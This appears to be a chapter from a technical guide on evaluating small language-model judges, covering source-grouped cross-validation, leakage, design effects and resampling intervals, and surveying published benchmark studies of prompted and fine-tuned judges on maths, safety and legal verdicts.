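A team that adapts a judge, by whatever method, needs to test it on labelled outputs it wasn't trained on. With only 600 labelled summaries, setting many aside for testing leaves too few for training. Cross-validation avoids this problem. The team divides the summaries into, say, five folds of 120, trains a judge on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Every summary then has a verdict from a judge that wasn't trained on it.

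A row split, which assigns each summary to a fold at random, is the simplest method but the wrong choice for most judges, because the 600 summaries come from only 100 passages.

### How a row split leaks

Summaries of the same passage can be called siblings. Under a random five-fold row split, a test summary shares its fold with 119 of the other 599 summaries. The chance that all five of its siblings are among those 119 is

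$$\frac{\binom{119}{5}}{\binom{599}{5}} \approx 0.0003$$

So a test summary has a 99.97% chance of having at least one sibling in the training data, and on average it has four.

Summaries of the same passage share names, numbers and events, are about equally hard to get right, and often have the same label. If some are in the training set and others are in the test set, a judge can learn that one confusing passage tends to produce unfaithful summaries, then flag any test summary that mentions the same events. This leakage of information about the test items into training raises the test score but doesn't help the judge with passages it has never seen.

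The effect can be large. Suppose the labels of two siblings have a correlation of 0.4, and the error rates of the passages follow a beta distribution (a standard model for rates that vary between groups). A rule that ignores a summary's text and flags it whenever at least two of its four training siblings were unfaithful would have a sensitivity of 67%, a specificity of 84% and a balanced accuracy of 75%, almost as good as Judge A's 77%. On new passages there are no siblings to count, so the rule's balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

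In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to label chatbot responses as harmful or safe. Sixteen models had answered every question, so splitting by row would have put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. A question that drew a harmful answer from one model may well draw one from another, so the classifier could learn to recognise the question instead of judging the answer. The researchers therefore kept all answers to a question in the same fold.

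In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In earlier versions of the work, Kirin built several rows from each item and then split the rows at random, so rows from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets. Kirin reports that this overlap inflated the earlier results.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset that stores examples in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. A row split often separated a pair between the training and test sets, and the classifier then gave the test example the label of its training partner, which was wrong. Accuracy was 24%, far below chance, compared with 56% when the split kept pairs together. A judge's training data could have the same structure if someone made unfaithful summaries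 by changing one fact in faithful ones.

### Building the folds

A source-grouped split keeps all outputs from one source in the same fold. The procedure is short:

1. Give every output the identifier of its source.
2. Merge sources that are near-duplicates into one group.
3. Assign whole groups to folds, placing the largest groups first and always adding to the smallest fold.
4. Check in code that no group appears in two folds.
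5. For each fold, train on the other folds and judge the one left out.

With 100 unrelated passages, each of the five folds has 20 passages and 120 summaries, the same number of summaries as under a row split. The number of training runs is also the same, so splitting by passage takes no extra computing.

The folds may still differ in their share of unfaithful summaries. Under the assumptions above, the number of unfaithful summaries in a random fold of 20 passages has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 7, so one fold could easily have 20 and another 40. A stratified grouped split makes the shares more even. It counts the faithful and unfaithful summaries in each group, starts with the groups whose two counts differ most, and puts each group in the fold where it best keeps the label shares equal. The Python library scikit-learn implements this as StratifiedGroupKFold, which Jeon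 and colleagues used.

Folds can be balanced only approximately, because groups can't be broken up. In *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 4-bit models on 1,635 posts by 153 people. The text was human-written and the models were larger than most local judges, but the splitting problem was the same. They grouped posts by author and stratified by risk level. Each fold had 29 to 32 authors, but the number of posts ranged from 277 to 410 because some people had written far more than others.

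A team that keeps adding data needs existing passages to stay in the same folds. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends using a hash, a fixed function that turns the source's identifier into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by five gives the fold. Adding a passage then doesn't move the others, whereas a random shuffle can rearrange everything when the dataset grows, even with the same seed. Because a hash ignores the labels, it can't balance them across folds. One solution is to choose a permanent test set by hash and use stratified folds, which balance the labels, for the remaining data.

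**Merging near-duplicates.** Two news agencies may report the same event in almost the same words, so that two passages with different identifiers are really one source. A program can find such cases by comparing every pair of passages, for instance by the share of five-word sequences they have in common. A set of 100 passages has only 4,950 pairs. The program links each pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and puts all linked passages in one group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go in the same group even if A and C differ. Too low a threshold can link most of the data into a single group, so it is worth reading some pairs just above and just below it.

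After splitting, the team can find the most similar training passage for each test passage and look at the closest matches. *Refnd* (2026) applied this check to peptides (short chains of amino acids). Under a random split, many test peptides had a nearly identical neighbour in training. Grouping by similarity left only a few test peptides above the similarity limit, probably because the program's fast approximate search missed some matches.

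Text similarity doesn't catch every connection between items. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) examined a dataset with several different questions about each scientist. A classifier could learn about a scientist from one question and use it on another, so all questions about the same scientist had to be grouped together. Prompts written from a template present a similar problem, so *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) kept all variants of each test scenario together. A team can often find these groups in its own records, such as which template or story each item came from.

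### Keeping every choice inside the training folds

Grouping by source doesn't help if a team then uses the test folds to make decisions, such as trying 50 judges on the same test set and reporting the best result. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculated that if all 50 have a true accuracy of 86% and make unrelated errors, the best would be expected to score 91.2% on 200 independent items by luck. Fifty wordings of one prompt would share most of their errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but picking the best wording would still inflate a zero-shot judge's score.

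Nested cross-validation treats every such choice as part of training. With 100 passages it could work like this:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 20 passages.
2. Divide the other 80 passages into four inner folds, again by source.
3. For each candidate setting, train on three inner folds and judge the fourth, until every inner fold has been judged.
4. Choose the setting with the best inner score, and use the inner verdicts to choose the threshold and the stopping point.
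5. Train on all 80 passages with those choices and judge the outer fold once.
6. Repeat for the other four outer folds.

A setting here is a combination of prompt wording, in-context examples, learning rate and anything else the team might adjust. The team may choose different settings in different outer folds, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than one particular judge. To get the judge it will use, the team runs the selection again on all 100 passages.

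With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $S$ settings, this takes $K_o(K_i S + 1)$ training runs, or 125 for five outer folds, four inner folds and six settings. Using a single validation fold takes fewer runs. For one of their baselines, Feng and colleagues trained on three folds, used the fourth to choose which saved version of the model to keep, and tested on the fifth. With six settings and each fold used once for testing, that would take 30 runs.

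Nesting takes little extra computation when only the prompt changes, because a zero-shot verdict doesn't depend on the folds. The team can run six wordings over all 600 summaries once and store the 3,600 verdicts. For each fold, it picks the wording that did best on the other four folds. At the price given earlier for Qwen 3 8B, the verdicts would cost less than a dollar in total.

In one experiment, Feng and colleagues chose prompts for GPT-5.4 by how well they scored on the same five folds used for the reported results, so those scores were not held out. They disclosed this and warned against comparing these scores with their held-out ones.

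In-context examples, like training data, should not share sources with the test set. A team that uses one fixed prompt with eight examples from eight passages has to drop all 48 summaries of those passages from the test.

Data augmentation should come after the split and apply only to the training folds. A team short of unfaithful summaries might paraphrase the ones it has or insert invented claims into faithful ones. If it then splits by row, versions of the same summary end up in both training and test, as happened in a comparison of prompting and fine-tuning covered later. Splitting by source after augmentation would keep those versions together, but the test set would still contain artificial summaries, so the score would partly measure how well the judge spots artificial errors.

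Test data can leak even without labels. For example, using the test summaries as the batch for batch calibration is fair only if the judge will also receive whole batches when deployed.

### Matching the split to the claim

Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new when the model is in use, and then holding out exactly that. For a summary judge there are several possibilities:

| What will be new in use | What to hold out |
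|---|---|
| More outputs from known passages and generators | Individual summaries |
| Passages | All summaries of a passage |
| Generators | All summaries by a generator |
| Passages and generators | Both at once |
| The kind of material | A whole corpus |

Splitting by passage tests the judge only on new passages, since all six generators still appear in both the training and test data. This matters because models have recognisable styles. *READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 100 models to each of 500 prompts, then trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a small language model as it processed the answers. From a single answer to a new prompt, the classifier identified the right generator 50.4% of the time, against 1% by chance.

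A judge could use this as a shortcut. Suppose one of the six generators is unfaithful in 50% of its summaries and the other five in 20%, which gives the same 25% overall. A judge that only recognised the bad generator and flagged all its summaries would have a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 89% and a balanced accuracy of 61%. A source-grouped split wouldn't expose this shortcut, which would fail as soon as the team changed generators.

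To test for new passages and new generators together, it helps to picture the data as a grid with 100 rows for the passages and six columns for the generators. Holding out 20 passages and one generator cuts the grid into four blocks:

| | Five known generators | One new generator |
|---|---|---|
| 80 known passages | 400 summaries for training | 80 summaries left out of training |
| 20 new passages | 100 summaries left out of training | 20 summaries for the main test |

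The judge trains on 400 summaries instead of 480, and only 20 summaries have both a new passage and a new generator. Testing all 600 this way takes 30 training runs instead of five, because each combination of the five passage folds and six generators needs its own run.

The team can also test the same trained judge on the 180 summaries in the other two blocks, which are 100 summaries of new passages by known generators and 80 summaries of known passages by the new generator. Over the 30 runs, each of the three tests covers all 600 summaries, so the team can see whether new passages or new generators are harder for the judge. The later section on held-out experiments reports measured differences of this kind.

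Closely related generators should be held out together. When Liu and colleagues combined 100 answers from each unknown model, the few remaining mistakes were all between models of the same family. If the training data includes one version of a model, a slightly newer version barely counts as an unseen source.

Holding out a corpus usually changes several things at once. Jeon and colleagues tested their classifiers on two benchmarks that were absent from training, with answers from four models. A fall in accuracy could come from the new questions or from the new models, and two of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were not new because they had also written training answers. The labels also came from the benchmarks and described the question, not the answer, so a polite refusal of a harmful request was labelled "harmful", and a classifier could do well by reading only the question.

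### Leaving out one source at a time

The most extreme source-grouped split holds out a single source in each run. For the 100 passages, this means training 100 judges, each on 99 passages, and testing each on the six summaries of the passage it didn't see. The training sets are nearly full size, so the score is less pessimistic than one from judges trained on 80 passages.

Leaving out one item at a time takes more computing than ten-fold cross-validation but doesn't reliably give a more precise estimate. Baygin and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 simulated datasets of 80 independent items each. With a stable linear classifier, the standard deviation of the estimate was 5.5 points for leaving one out and 6.0 for ten folds. With a decision tree, which can change a great deal when one training item changes, it was 8.8 for leaving one out and 7.5 for ten folds. A judge fine-tuned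 on a few hundred labels may behave more like the tree, since its results can vary a lot with the random seed.

Scores for single passages are also hard to interpret. Under the beta distribution assumed earlier, about 46 of the 100 passages would have no unfaithful summaries, so sensitivity would be undefined for them.

The method is more useful when the sources are large and few, such as three corpora, because the team will want to see each result. But three results are weak evidence of how the model will do on a fourth corpus. In an invented example by Baygin and colleagues, a model scored 89%, 80% and 61% at three hospitals it had not trained on. The mean is 77%, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives 41% to 112%, so listing the three scores is more informative than reporting an interval.

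### Combining the folds into one score

After cross-validation, a team can pool all 600 held-out verdicts in one confusion matrix, or score each fold separately and average the five results. The two methods can give different results when folds differ in size. Baygin and colleagues give an example with one fold of 10 items and one of 90. Averaging gives an accuracy of 85% and an F1 of 73%, while pooling gives an accuracy of 81% and an F1 of 80%.

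Pooling the folds usually gives the better main result for yes/no verdicts, because each item counts equally and anyone can recompute every measure from the four counts. Pooling is less suitable for measures that rank outputs by their log-odds, because each fold has its own judge and a log-odds of 1 may mean something different for each judge. It is safer to compute these measures within each fold and average the results.

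The spread between folds is worth reporting, but it isn't a proper margin of error. Any two of the five judges share three quarters of their training data, so their results are not independent.

Even when folds are split by source, a good pooled score can hide a judge's failure to detect faults in the output. Some sources are harder than others, and the judge may only be recognising the hard ones. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) took prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B had given five safe answers and predicted, from the prompts alone, which ones would produce an unsafe answer among 150 more. Their model had been trained on prompts with different intents. Of the tenth of prompts it ranked as riskiest, 41% went on to produce an unsafe answer, compared with 16% overall.

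Comparing outputs within a source removes this advantage. Kirin's probe read the start of an answer and predicted whether the answer would be correct. On one set of new questions, the model's confidence and simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, so its scores reflected more than the question's difficulty. A team can run the same test on its judge's log-odds, using the passages that have both faithful and unfaithful summaries.

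### How much information 600 labels carry

Siblings also make a test less precise than the number of labels suggests, even when the split is right. Let $m$ be the number of outputs per source and $\rho$ the correlation between the judge's results (right or wrong) on two outputs from the same source. The variance of the accuracy is then larger than for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

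$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With six summaries per passage and a correlation of 0.4, $D = 1 + 5 \times 0.4 = 3$, so the 600 labels carry as much information as 200 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for Judge A's accuracy of 85% grows from 2.9 to 4.9 percentage points.

By the same formula, a fixed number of labels is worth more when it is spread over more passages. With the same correlation, 600 labels on 200 passages, three per passage, would be worth 333 independent labels, and 600 labels on 600 passages would be worth the full 600. Adding more generators to the original 100 passages helps very little, because even an unlimited number of summaries would be worth only 100/0.4 = 250 independent labels.

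Design effects vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when chatbots mention people by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.26 and the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without a correction for grouping on three tests of language models. The corrected error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage; 1.88 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages; and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2.

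A tiny correlation within groups can matter if the groups are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two models on about 12,000 exam questions in 14 subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.0002, but the design effect was 1.19. The same could happen with a test set drawn from a few large corpora.

The design effect is an approximation that works best when all sources have about the same number of outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model as the more rigorous option, which gives each group its own failure rate. Miller's corrected standard error needs no estimate of $\rho$ at all. Apart from a negligible term, it is

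$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{ic} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs, $s_{ic}$ is 1 if the judge is right about output $i$ from source $c$ and 0 if it is wrong, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall accuracy. If the judge's errors cluster in a few passages, the inner sums are large and so is the standard error.

### Intervals from resampling sources

Balanced accuracy, F1 and kappa have no such simple formula, but resampling works for all of them. The program draws 100 passages at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and includes all six summaries each time it draws a passage. It computes the measure on this sample, repeats both steps several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) did this for a judge that compared four responses per prompt, resampling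 whole prompts 5,000 times. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function for it.

Drawing single outputs instead of whole sources makes the intervals too narrow, by roughly a third in *Who Gets Named*. To compare two judges, the program should use the same draws for both and record the difference between their scores each time. Passages that are hard for both judges then affect both scores alike, so the difference can be more precise than either score.

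These intervals reflect only the choice of passages, because the verdicts stay fixed. They leave out the variation from retraining the judge, which the team can measure by repeating the cross-validation a few times with different seeds.

Resampling also needs enough sources. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from economics that standard errors corrected for grouping tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models and found that, with little data, even intervals that allowed for grouping missed the true accuracy too often. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy. One hundred passages should be enough for resampling, but the 20 in a single test fold may not be, and six generators are far too few.

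### When the sources are already known

Splitting by source makes a judge look worse than it is when the judge will only ever see known sources. For example, a team might run the same 100 passages through every new version of its summariser and use the judge to check the results. The team would already have labelled summaries of every passage, and the judge could reasonably learn from them. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about medical recordings, where a model tailored to one patient can properly train on that patient's earlier recordings. Judges that researchers train separately for each search topic, covered later, are another example.

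In this case, the new summaries will come from a new version of the summariser, so training on the older versions and testing on the latest one is still more realistic than a random row split. The team should also remove test summaries that are identical to training summaries, since two versions can produce the same text.

The team should then compare the judge with the rule that only counts how many other summaries of the same passage are unfaithful. If that rule has a balanced accuracy of 75%, a judge with 77% adds little to a list of difficult passages. To estimate the margin of error, the program can keep all 100 passages in every draw and resample the summaries within each passage, since the passages won't change. If the team later adds passages, it will need a score from a source-grouped split for those.

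## Benchmark tests of small models judging without training

A judge that works from instructions alone needs no training data, so researchers can test it on every labelled output they have. In SLMJury, Laddha and colleagues had sixteen judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters mark 64,824 answers correct or incorrect. The answers came from two generators, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each answered 32,412 questions from eight public benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks consist of maths problems, two of school science questions, and three test common sense and general knowledge. The tasks in these last three are to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text (HellaSwag), identify what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) and answer questions about popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Thirteen of the judges marked every answer twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens and once with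 a limit of 8,192, which left room to reason first. The other three always reason, so they used only the higher limit.

Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy, 89.55% with ten tokens. Qwen3-14B scored 89.51%, and Phi-4-mini reached 88.2% with only 3.8 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-1B scored 43% with ten tokens and 66% with reasoning.

Overall, 68% of the answers were correct, based on the generators' accuracy on each benchmark weighted by its size. A program that always outputs "correct" would therefore have beaten Llama-3.2-1B, even when that model reasoned. Phi-4 scored 21 points above this baseline. Among the three best judges, 60% to 65% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted. For Phi-4, this implies that it caught about 79% of wrong answers and passed about 94% of correct ones, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.75.

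Small differences between the judges are less certain than the number of verdicts suggests. Laddha and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.12 points, calculated as if all the verdicts were independent. But a third of the questions come from GSM-Plus, which consists of eight altered versions of every problem in GSM8K, which is also one of the benchmarks. Up to 18 answers can therefore come from the same GSM8K problem.

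### Mathematics and common sense

The table compares two of the judges with the always-"correct" baseline on each benchmark. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Always "correct" | Phi-4, 10 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 10 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 89.0 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| GSM-Plus (maths) | 69.7 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 94.5 |
| MATH (maths) | 63.4 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
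| ARC-Easy (science) | 85.1 | 88.0 | 60.8 | 85.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.7 | 88.1 | 60.0 | 84.9 |
| HellaSwag (general) | 61.4 | 79.5 | 55.4 | 75.7 |
| WinoGrande (general) | 73.0 | 93.9 | 64.4 | 85.4 |
| TruthfulQA (general) | 60.2 | 86.0 | 56.4 | 80.3 |
| All, weighted by size | 68.4 | 89.6 | 77.5 | 86.6 |

With ten tokens, Qwen2.5-7B matched Phi-4 at judging maths but fell below the baseline on all five other benchmarks. It averaged 37 points lower on the general benchmarks than on maths, while Phi-4 and the larger Qwen3 models averaged about 10 points lower. Laddha and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's training concentrated on mathematics. A team that chose a judge by its maths results alone could easily pick one that fails on other material.

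HellaSwag accounts for about six in ten of Phi-4's errors. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores there to the common sense that the questions require, although the judges only needed to compare the letter the generator chose with the correct letter, which was in the prompt. Six judges from two model families also had suspiciously similar scores when they reasoned, between 79.2% and 79.7%. Faulty labels could explain this. If the labelling program sometimes extracted the wrong letter from a generator's answer, every good judge would be marked wrong on the same items. The published reliability check measures how often the program found an answer, but not whether it was the one the generator chose.

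Shared labelling errors would also help explain why voting improved the results so little. The best panel of three judges scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone.

### When reasoning helps

Reasoning raised the overall accuracy of seven of the 13 judges and lowered that of the other six. On maths, eight judges did better with a ten-token answer, and the five that did better with reasoning all had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Comparing a number with a reference answer takes little reasoning, and a long explanation gives the judge more chances to go wrong. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96% to 85.5% when it reasoned. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with plausible steps but a wrong final answer, which it accepted after following the steps, although it had been instructed to ignore them.

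On the general benchmarks, reasoning helped eight of the 13. The largest gains were 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA and 23 points for Qwen3-4B on WinoGrande. Laddha and colleagues explain the WinoGrande gain by saying that working out what a pronoun refers to takes several steps. But a judge with the reference answer doesn't have to work this out, so reasoning may instead have helped it find the generator's final choice in a long response. The Qwen3 models also sampled their words at random when reasoning but not when giving short answers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

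Reasoning helped the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-1B, mostly by getting it to do the task at all. With ten tokens, it scored 32% on GSM8K, where 89% of the answers were correct, so it must have failed to pass nearly two thirds of the correct ones. Reasoning raised its score to 75%, still below the baseline.

Instructions also affected weaker judges more. A prompt telling the judge to be a lenient teacher and give partial credit cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87% to 77%, but changed Qwen3-14B's by only 0.1 points. A prompt to be strict had little effect on Phi-4-mini's accuracy when it gave short answers, but cut it from 88% to 76% when it reasoned, because it marked more correct answers as wrong.

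### Why the best binary judge ranked ninth at scoring conversations

Phi-4 ranked ninth in a test with 80 two-part conversations, which the judges scored from 1 to 5. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of the two larger models, compared with 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning. A conversation has no reference answer, so the judge has to weigh accuracy, depth and helpfulness against one another. Laddha and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning helps judges do this.

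However, Phi-4 came first when the judges scored 1,600 summaries and their scores were compared with human scores. Across all 16 judges, accuracy on correct/incorrect verdicts correlated strongly with agreement with people on summaries (0.84) and less strongly with agreement with the two large models on conversations (0.61). Phi-4's ninth place may therefore partly reflect how those two models score, and 80 questions is a small sample for ranking 16 judges.

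### Judging without a reference answer

The judges in SLMJury saw the reference answer for every question, but many teams won't have reference answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they help. At least two people labeled each of its 2,000 answers, half of which were correct. With the reference in the prompt, Qwen3-8B judged 94% of the answers correctly, Phi-4 89% and Llama-3.2-1B 44%. Removing the reference lowered accuracy by about 5% to 18%, depending on the judge.

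Some answers are hard to judge even with a reference. Yan and colleagues also built a set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had disagreed, 709 of them wrong. Phi-4 scored 57% on this set. Qwen3-8B scored 70.9%, the same score as a program that always outputs "wrong".

In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) gave the judges no reference. The judges assessed GPT-4o-mini's answers to MATH problems, selected so that about half were right. Phi-4 judged 67% of the algebra answers correctly, compared with 92% on MATH in SLMJury. It caught only 34% of the wrong answers, so it must have accepted nearly all the right ones. Llama-3.1-8B caught 5%. The two studies used different generators and selections of problems, so the missing reference may not explain the whole gap, but accepting wrong answers is a natural mistake for a judge that can't solve the problem. Untrained judges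 of legal text, covered in the next section, also lean towards "yes".

Reasoning did not reliably help here either. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its score by 6 points on number theory but lowered it by 3 on counting and probability.

Debate between judges helped in one study and hurt in the other. Three copies of Qwen3-14B, given different instructions and no reference answer, read one another's arguments and then voted, which raised accuracy on algebra from 67% to 78%. Phi-4 and the Gemma models improved less consistently. In SLMJury, where the judges had the reference answer, every debate did worse than its best member working alone. When three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, a judge with the right verdict changed it in 35% to 40% of cases. Debate may be more useful when judges have to find errors in a solution than when they only have to compare two answers.

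How much a reference answer helps a judge depends on what the judge already knows. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,200 model answers, mostly to questions about business and finance. Without a correct reference, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Giving the judges an expert's reference answer largely fixed this, and Qwen 2.5 7B with such a reference could outperform the much larger GPT-4o without one.

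The reference has to be right, though. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. Krumdick and colleagues also checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark and found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and Kang (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges may ignore a reference that contradicts what they learned in training.

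Checking the 600 news summaries falls between these conditions. The passage contains the evidence, so the judge doesn't need to know the facts already, but it has to find the relevant sentence for every claim. Small models would probably do worse on this task than SLMJury's results suggest.

### Safety verdicts under five prompts

Many safety verdicts rely on a written rule because there is no reference answer. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general models on 534 items in eight sets. The models ranged from one with 125 million parameters to commercial models such as GPT-4o. Six sets ask whether a text contains something undesirable, such as instructions for a crime, personal data or remarks that could harm a brand. The other two ask whether an answer is true according to a reference and whether two statements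 mean the same thing. One person labelled all the items. The two labels were roughly equally common, so a program that flagged every item would have an F1 of about 0.67.

Each judge had to return its verdict and a short explanation as JSON, a standard format that programs can read. Seven models failed to do so in at least 90% of trial answers. They were Granite 3.1 MoE 3B and every model with up to 1.5 billion parameters except Qwen2.5 1.5B. Many of them might have managed a one-word verdict, since Llama-3.2-1B failed here but usually gave a readable short answer in SLMJury. Later experiments with altered inputs examine how the required format affects the verdicts.

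Biskupski and Kleber then ran the remaining 30 models with five prompts on about 30 items from each set. To be kept, models with up to 9 billion parameters needed a mean F1 of at least 0.85, and larger or commercial ones needed more than 0.90. Twelve models remained, four of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. Phi-4 isn't among them because it ran slowly and was no more accurate than models of similar or smaller size. Content filters blocked three OpenAI reasoning models from judging harmful text.

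The five prompts differed in how much help they gave:

- a basic instruction, with the verdict before the explanation
- the same instruction, with the explanation first
- a detailed list of rules
- the detailed rules plus two worked examples, one for each label
- the detailed rules plus an instruction to write its own answer to the user's question first and compare

Having the model write its own answer first gave worse and less consistent results than the rules alone, so Biskupski and Kleber dropped that prompt, along with the one that put the verdict first. On the full data, GPT-4o had the highest F1, 0.96, with the worked examples. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that extra guidance such as examples helped most models with 14 billion parameters or more, while most smaller ones did as well or better with a simpler prompt. Among models below 32 billion parameters, however, their more detailed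 analysis names only Qwen2.5 14B as benefiting, so the evidence for worked examples in small judges comes from one model. On a different task, judging whether code is correct, *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) found that two examples made no significant difference.

The worked examples also had a practical drawback. When the prompt included them, open models with up to 32 billion parameters returned valid output only 74% to 85% of the time on the jailbreak set, where each item contains two questions and two answers. Longer prompts may make small models more likely to deviate from the required format.

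Nearly every combination of model and prompt performed worse when the judge was asked to review its own verdict, and Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B declined the most. Repeating the same prompt five times gave the same verdict at least 95.5% of the time, so most of the judges' errors were consistent and repetition would not remove them.

Biskupski and Kleber also tested five models already fine-tuned for judging or safety filtering. All had a lower average F1 than Qwen2.5 7B with a basic prompt. Granite 3 Guardian, the best of the five, beat Qwen on four of the six kinds of undesirable content, so it was useful for tasks close to its intended purpose. Llama Guard 3 did poorly on brand harm, and the two ShieldGemma models performed close to chance. Prometheus 2, designed to accept custom criteria, beat Qwen only on personal information. Biskupski and Kleber suspect that the yes/no format, which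 it was not trained on, or the lack of reference answers lowered its scores.

The sets are small, with only 34 jailbreak items, and the models and prompts were chosen using part of the final test data, which slightly inflates the final scores. With only one annotator, there is also no way to tell whether an F1 of 0.96 is close to the agreement between two people.

### What fixed prompts leave open

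Anyone can reuse a published prompt, so each score in these studies is roughly the minimum to expect from that model on similar material. A better prompt or a tuned threshold might raise it. Neither SLMJury nor Biskupski and Kleber trained their judges on the task, so their rankings could change after training. A weak zero-shot judge may only have applied the instructions incorrectly, and training on a few hundred labels could correct that.

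The floor also applies only to the labelling rule used in the test. In Biskupski and Kleber's detailed prompt, a response counts as harmful if someone could misuse its information, even if the response is a warning. A team that permits warnings would label some responses differently, and a model that did well under the first rule might keep applying that rule. The team would need its own labelled outputs even to choose between untrained judges.

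## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same labels

A team has to test instructions, examples and training on the same labels and the same held-out outputs to find out which works best. No published study seems to have done this for yes/no verdicts on generated text with folds split by source. The closest studies use human-written text, graded scores or pairwise choices. Some also compare a small trained model with large prompted ones, so the effects of training and size can't be separated.

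### Court decisions: yes/no labels with grouped folds

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, asked whether a passage from a French court decision applies a given article of the Civil Code without citing it. Legal experts labelled 1,015 pairs of a passage and an article, taken from 829 decisions, and the final label was "yes" for 44% of the pairs. The researchers split the pairs into five folds, keeping all pairs from the same decision in the same fold. The passages were written by courts rather than models, but as with the news summaries, the judge compares two texts and answers yes or no.

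Ten untrained models answered from instructions alone, and their share of "yes" answers ranged from 22% to 96%. Nine of the ten said "yes" too often. For few-shot judging, a keyword search picked similar pairs from the training folds, half labelled "yes" and half "no", and skipped any pair with the same article. For training, the researchers froze the language models and fitted a small classifier to their internal activations, like the probes described earlier. They didn't fine-tune any of the large language models, so the last column of the table probably understates what LoRA could do. All figures in the table are Matthews correlations.

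| Model | No examples | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 | not tested |
| SaulLM-7B | 0.03 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.47 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised scores by at most 0.02, while fine-tuning raised them by 0.18 for Llama and 0.44 for SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal text. Before fine-tuning, SaulLM answered "yes" to 95% of the pairs, so its verdicts were almost useless even though its activations held the information needed for better ones. Floro and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models that read text but don't generate it. These scored 0.43 and 0.35.

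However, a logistic regression on word counts reached 0.41, higher than any prompted model. This suggests that simple patterns account for much of the gain from training. For example, the classifier may have learned that courts seldom apply certain articles. The benchmark has only 418 articles, and splitting by decision lets the same article appear in both training and test folds. The prompted models were not given examples of the article in question, because the search for examples skipped it.

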